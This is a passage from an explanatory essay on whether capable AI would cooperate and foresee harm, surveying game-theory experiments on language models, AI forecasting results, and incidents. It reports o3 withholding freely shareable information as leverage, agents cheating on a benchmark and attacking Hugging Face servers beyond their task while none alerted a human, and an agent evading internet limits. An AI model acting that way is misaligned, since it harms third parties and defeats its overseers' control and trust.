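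Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found a similar gap in a one-round game with four players. Each player could keep 100 points or put them into a pot that was doubled and shared equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and its reasoning model o1 in only 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 trials, and its reasoning version in two. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials without extended reasoning and 93 with it, so reasoning does not have to make a model selfish.

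Models differ from one another in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o write out its reasoning before choosing. When it reasoned in 15 steps, it contributed in only 33% of trials. The instructions had not told it to be selfish, but in one trial it wrote itself a five-step plan that ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". GPT-4o seems to have treated the question as a problem of maximising its own score once it began to analyse it.

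Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, the o1 agents free-rode on the GPT-4o agents and earned more than them, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. The GPT-4o agents also contributed less often as the rounds went on.

Newer models have replaced all of those in both studies, so the exact figures say little about AI systems in late 2026.

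### Helping when it costs nothing

In these games, a selfish agent has a reason not to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send any piece for free, and the sender kept its own copy. Each agent earned money from the tasks it finished, but the instructions told all of them to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

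The best policy is simply to ask for everything you need, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as you can. A program that followed it completed 204 tasks on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many and o3-mini 50%, but o3, which is more capable than o3-mini, completed only 17%.

Yadav and his co-authors compared the output of eight models with their scores on a public ranking, in which people vote for the better of two replies. They found no significant correlation (r = 0.16, p = 0.71), but with only eight models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result shows that a more capable model can cooperate much less than a weaker one, but not that capability makes no difference in general.

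A group might finish few tasks because its agents will not help each other or because they are bad at the work. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version the computer made all the necessary requests, so a low output suggested that agents were not answering them. In the other it answered every request truthfully, so a low output suggested that agents were failing to ask for the right pieces or to submit their tasks. The table gives output as a percentage of what the simple program achieved:

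| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

o3 could do the work almost perfectly when the computer guaranteed the help it needed, but it did not give that help to others. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It answered requests well and organised its own tasks badly.

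The method may not completely separate the two causes. When nothing was automated, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received, which does not look like unwillingness. Yet its output fell to 17% when the computer made the requests, perhaps because the automatic requests were harder to keep up with.

The private notes that the agents wrote before each action give further evidence about o3. 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Bargaining makes sense when goods are scarce, but here every agent could have had a copy of all the information. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may be rationalisations and not the real causes of what the agents did.

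Small changes greatly increased o3's output. It nearly tripled, to about half of what the simple program achieved, when the researchers paid agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the value of a task. Spelling out the best policy raised output by 83%. Designers who noticed the problem could therefore make an agent much more helpful without making it more intelligent.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

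*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let AI agents change the rules of their game, which none of the students in the prisoner's dilemma experiments could do. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own points.

The agents first played four social dilemmas once each, with no way to make an agreement. The recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first, so the gap between reasoning and other models had largely disappeared. The exception was GPT-4o, from 2024, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and his co-authors suspect that companies now train all their models on written examples of reasoning, including those that answer without reasoning first.

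They then added arrangements that can make cooperation profitable. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. The players could sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that player 2 points. One player's points would then be:

| Choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
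|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

The contract makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, even for someone who cares only about points.

A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Each player may let the mediator decide for them. It cooperates for both players if both use it, and defects for a player who uses it alone. If the other player uses the mediator, a player gets 2 points by using it too and at most 1 by refusing. If the other player doesn't use it, the mediator defects, which is the best reply anyway, so using the mediator is never the worse choice.

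The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves, then voted on which to use. The researchers also tested repeated games with the same partner, and games in which each agent met a new partner every round but could see that partner's record. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defected and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperated. For the last column, the researchers simulated users who switched to whichever models earned most.

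| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, detailed records | 23% | not tested |
| New partners, simple records | 32% | not tested |
| Same partner, repeated rounds | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users who copied the highest earners ended up with greedy assistants, at least in large groups. Here, the same kind of copying led to almost complete cooperation, because contracts, mediators and lasting partnerships made cooperation more rewarding. But these games had only two or three players, and agreements are harder to reach among 64 players.

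Repetition worked much less well when partners changed. In two of the games, most models took advantage of a new partner in at least half of first rounds, before anyone had a record. More detailed records did not help either, even though they showed how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, which should make it easier to tell a greedy player from one who was only punishing greed. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) is more hopeful about agents that can gossip about one another in public. When there was no fixed last round, its reasoning models generally cooperated more as later rounds counted for more. Tewolde and colleagues found no such pattern. A world with millions of AI agents would involve many meetings between strangers, so it matters whether reputations can be made to support cooperation.

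Both sides of the argument about superintelligence can use these results. Someone who doubts that intelligence brings restraint can point to the 7%. Capable agents in a one-off dilemma behaved like the ten factory managers, and the more capable models were no more cooperative than the rest. Someone more hopeful can reply that the same agents escaped the dilemma when they had the means to. In the public goods game, in which three players could pay into a shared pot, their contracts made cooperation the best choice whatever the others did in 94% of cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figure was 81%. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to use a good mediator when they had one. Intelligence therefore seems to help agents design and use institutions, even if it does not make them cooperate when they have none.

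The agents had help that superintelligences might lack. The computer enforced every contract for free, and nobody could hide a move or refuse to pay. Ten factory owners would have to build such a system before they could rely on it, and one of them might prefer to stay out. The contracts also divided the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of what full cooperation would have given it, while GPT-4o averaged 45%. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents might also cooperate at the expense of others, as the factory owners would if they agreed to ignore the village.

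### Is defecting the right answer?

A serious objection to treating defection in these games as a fault is that Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own points. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player without a contract always gets one more point by defecting, so an agent that defected chose correctly. By that standard, GPT-4o's generosity was a mistake that later models do not make.

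Another experiment supports this reading. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a "harmony game", in which a player does better by cooperating, whatever the partner does. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time, while models without reasoning did not fully understand the game. In the main experiment, the reasoning models also gave more weight to their partner's strategy. They seem to have followed the incentives, which do not always favour cooperation.

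The objection is weaker against the two earlier studies. Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told their agents to be selfish, so the selfish goal came from the reasoning models themselves, although a game with points may suggest it. The objection fails against the experiment with free information, because o3 was told to maximise the group's revenue, and withholding information that others needed could not serve that goal.

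Defecting may also be correct within a game and still have bad results outside it, as it did for the ten factory managers. The tests show what to expect if someone gives a capable agent a narrow goal, not that the agents' judgement is poor.

The wording and details of a test can also change the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Lorè and Heydari's distinction between reasoning about a game's structure and responding to its description, for example as an interaction between diplomats or between casual friends. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout answered without reasoning and cooperated 99% of the time when it could see the last three rounds but never when it could see the last five, a change that rational choice theory does not explain.

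Training seems to affect how much a model cooperates more than its size or reasoning ability does. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models were similarly good at coordinating and at thinking several steps ahead, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. From one generation to the next, cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models but rose from 8% to 57% among Google's comparable models. These opposite trends suggest that greater intelligence does not by itself have a strong effect on cooperation in either direction.

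Affonso also found that a company's larger models tended to cooperate more than its smaller ones. The difference may come partly from their opponents, because most of the large models played only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, while the small ones also played against each other.

The agents in these games knew that each game lasted ten rounds, so nobody could punish a defection in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, though he cannot rule out that it did not think the game through. A superintelligence that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro would protect a shared river only as long as others could retaliate.

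### Playing against a copy

Theorists disagree about whether a selfish player should always defect. If two players are exact copies and face the same choice, each might reason that the other will do whatever it does, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. This is a reason to cooperate under evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence of, but not under causal decision theory, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

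This matters for a superintelligence that can copy itself. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability p and otherwise defects. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an evidential reasoner expects 2p points from cooperating and 1 point from defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above one half.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the stated similarity rose, six of the nine switched to cooperation, and they cooperated every time once it reached 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity but in none at 100%.

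The models that cooperated usually explained that cooperating would serve their own interests. Kundu and his co-authors also cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more. Copies of a superintelligence might therefore cooperate without contracts even if each wanted resources for itself. However, the effect was much weaker in games with more than two players, and there could be millions of copies.

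Most of the models were also too easily persuaded. In a further test, the researchers told five of them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls, which has no bearing on how another player will behave. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. An agent could exploit such players just by convincing them that they were similar to it.

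## Observation: what deployed AI systems have done

Experimenters fix every consequence in a game in advance, but outside games an agent has to predict them. AI systems have become much better at forecasting real events, but they have still caused trouble for people who had nothing to do with their tasks.

### Forecasting contests

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest on Metaculus, a website where people and programs estimate how likely future events are. Hundreds of entrants forecast matters such as the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict new data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars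 on it.

Much of the progress in AI forecasting comes from better general-purpose models. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which draws together 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that the choice of model made the biggest difference in the first four of Metaculus's quarterly tournaments for AI forecasters. Good supporting software, such as tools that search for news or combine forecasts, improved results about as much as nine months of progress in the models. The importance of the model supports the common intuition that a more intelligent machine would have more foresight.

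The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus has made a stricter comparison, in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same questions. A score below zero means that the AI team did worse:

| Quarter | AI team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth, 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
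| First, 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second, 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The professionals led in every comparison, though chance could explain their lead in late 2024. The gap did not narrow over the year, perhaps because human forecasters use AI too. But the last comparison took place more than a year before the Cup win. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI systems would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

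Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. If AI systems kept improving at the same rate, they would catch up around November 2026.

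AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a little early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best of them, by Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. These results are compatible with equal skill but do not prove it.

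The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts that stay the same. The company has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says that its own statistical adjustment for the passing time is becoming less reliable. The institute plans to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026. The best AI systems are probably now close to the best people at forecasting events a few months ahead.

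### Consequences decades away

Pollution often takes much longer than a few months to show its effects. CFCs were in use for more than 40 years before anyone discovered that they damage ozone. The Cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in March 2026 that the ForecastBench questions with known answers were mostly the shortest-range ones. A forecaster can learn from three rounds of four-month questions a year, but may see only one 40-year question resolved in a career. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks that humans still have an advantage over AI in forecasts that span years, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

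A planner also needs to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, calls this a conditional forecast. The institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the post, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. The researchers expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

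Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose towns install water filters mainly when their rivers are already filthy. A forecaster could correctly predict that a town with filters will have dirtier water than a town without them, even though the filters make the water cleaner. To choose well, the planner must know how the filters affect the water. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can do what they can't do with a real river: reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the results.

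New technologies are even harder to forecast, because forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. Astral Codex Ten points out that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, for example, one forecast gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, within the year. Some experts think this is a single run of bad luck, since all the forecasts concern the same trend. If the method is at fault, a superintelligence that used it might also underestimate the side effects of its own inventions.

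### Crawlers that overloaded websites

Companies that train language models use crawlers, programs that download text and code from the internet. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers competing for training data took down some small code-hosting websites. The outages were accidental, but they had the same effect as an attack in which someone floods a site with requests until it stops responding.

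Suppose a site can answer 100 requests a second and ten crawlers each send 15. Any one of them would be harmless, but together they send 150, and the site fails for both its ordinary visitors and the crawlers. If one crawler stopped, the others would still send 135, so its owner would lose the data without saving the site. The owners are in much the same position as the ten factory managers.

However, we can learn little about intelligence from this case. A crawler can follow simple rules that a company has chosen, and the company could set it to send fewer requests. Systems built to serve AI caused the damage, but people could have foreseen and prevented it.

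### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, made many more decisions of their own. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products, and most of the agents involved used a research model it did not intend to release.

Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board, although OpenAI meant them to work separately, and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which gave them control of some of Hugging Face's servers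 and access to a limited amount of private data.

Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had found a way to cheat but believed that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents reached their answers, so the attack did not raise their scores.

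The agents cooperated better than most of those in the experimental games. METR noticed no free-riding, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. When the message board became overcrowded, an agent created a separate mailbox for its replies, and others copied the idea. The agents also developed ways to claim a job, ask others to wait or veto a plan, but these did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead.

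They were worse at looking after a facility they shared with others. On 4 July, before the attack, heavy use by agents knocked out an internal OpenAI service that supplied them with software. OpenAI later rebuilt the service, which erased an earlier message board that agents had been keeping there. Within days, agents in a new round of tests had built another board.

### Did the agents foresee the harm?

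The agents' written reasoning suggests that they gave the harm too little weight. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts seldom changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

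OpenAI quotes some agents that saw what the others were doing and refused to join in. Another agent chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using its access. When one agent proposed emailing a stranger to ask for data, another vetoed the plan as manipulative, and the first accepted the veto. The agents could evidently recognise an ethical limit and act on it, though most of them ignored a more important one.

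But an agent can know that an action is forbidden without foreseeing the damage. The agents may have had only a vague idea of how the attack would harm Hugging Face, and they were wrong about what they would gain from it. So they seem to have failed at foresight as well as restraint, though the lack of restraint is easier to see. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the research model. This harmed the agents themselves only if they cared whether the model stayed in use.

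The evidence about the agents' reasoning is also imperfect. What they wrote may be rationalisation, as with o3's private notes. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the AI analysts made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, so METR's account may be too charitable.

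### How much one incident can show

The attack proves that capable agents can behave this way, but not how often they would. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, but many of the others may never have found the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

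Neither percentage applies to AI in everyday use. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that accompany ChatGPT. METR did not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

It is also unclear whether such behaviour will persist. OpenAI thinks that training contributed to it by sometimes rewarding agents for cheating. The company is now training its models to stop and say so when a task is impossible. If that works, a more intelligent model could be a safer one. But the company had not solved the problem by September, when another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI also says that cheating has become more complex as models have become more capable, so the remaining failures could do more damage.

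### Electricity and air pollution

AI also causes a more familiar kind of pollution through the electricity its computers use. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh for 2030, which would raise data centres' share of the world's electricity demand from 1.5% in 2025 to about 3%. These totals include data centres that do little AI work, but consumption by those that focus on AI grew by 50% in 2025.

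AI's energy use grew despite gains in efficiency. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by at least 90% a year recently, but people have begun to use AI for much more demanding tasks. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text reply. If the energy per task falls by 90% but a user moves to tasks that needed 300 times as much, that user's consumption still rises thirtyfold. This parallels Pueyo's worry about efficient companies that use more resources.

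The IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, a little under 1% of the world's present fossil emissions. Local air pollution may matter more to people who live near a data centre. Some American developers plan to burn natural gas on site because a grid connection would take too long. Between 15 and 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form ozone and fine particles. The harm depends on the equipment, how long it runs and how many people live downwind.

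AI could also save energy, for example by helping factories and power grids run more efficiently. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use. This is roughly 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity data centres are likely to use in 2030. At today's average emissions per unit of energy, the saving would be about 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, three times the projected emissions from data centres.

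Those savings are far from certain because they depend on wider use of AI by industries that often lack the necessary data and skills. Faster economic growth from AI could also raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which might cancel much or all of the benefit. The IEA thinks energy policy and technology will matter far more than this extra growth.

People made the decisions behind this footprint. Companies chose where to build data centers and how much computing power to buy, and governments decided which fuels they could burn. The AI systems did not choose gas over solar power, so their emissions are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would choose.
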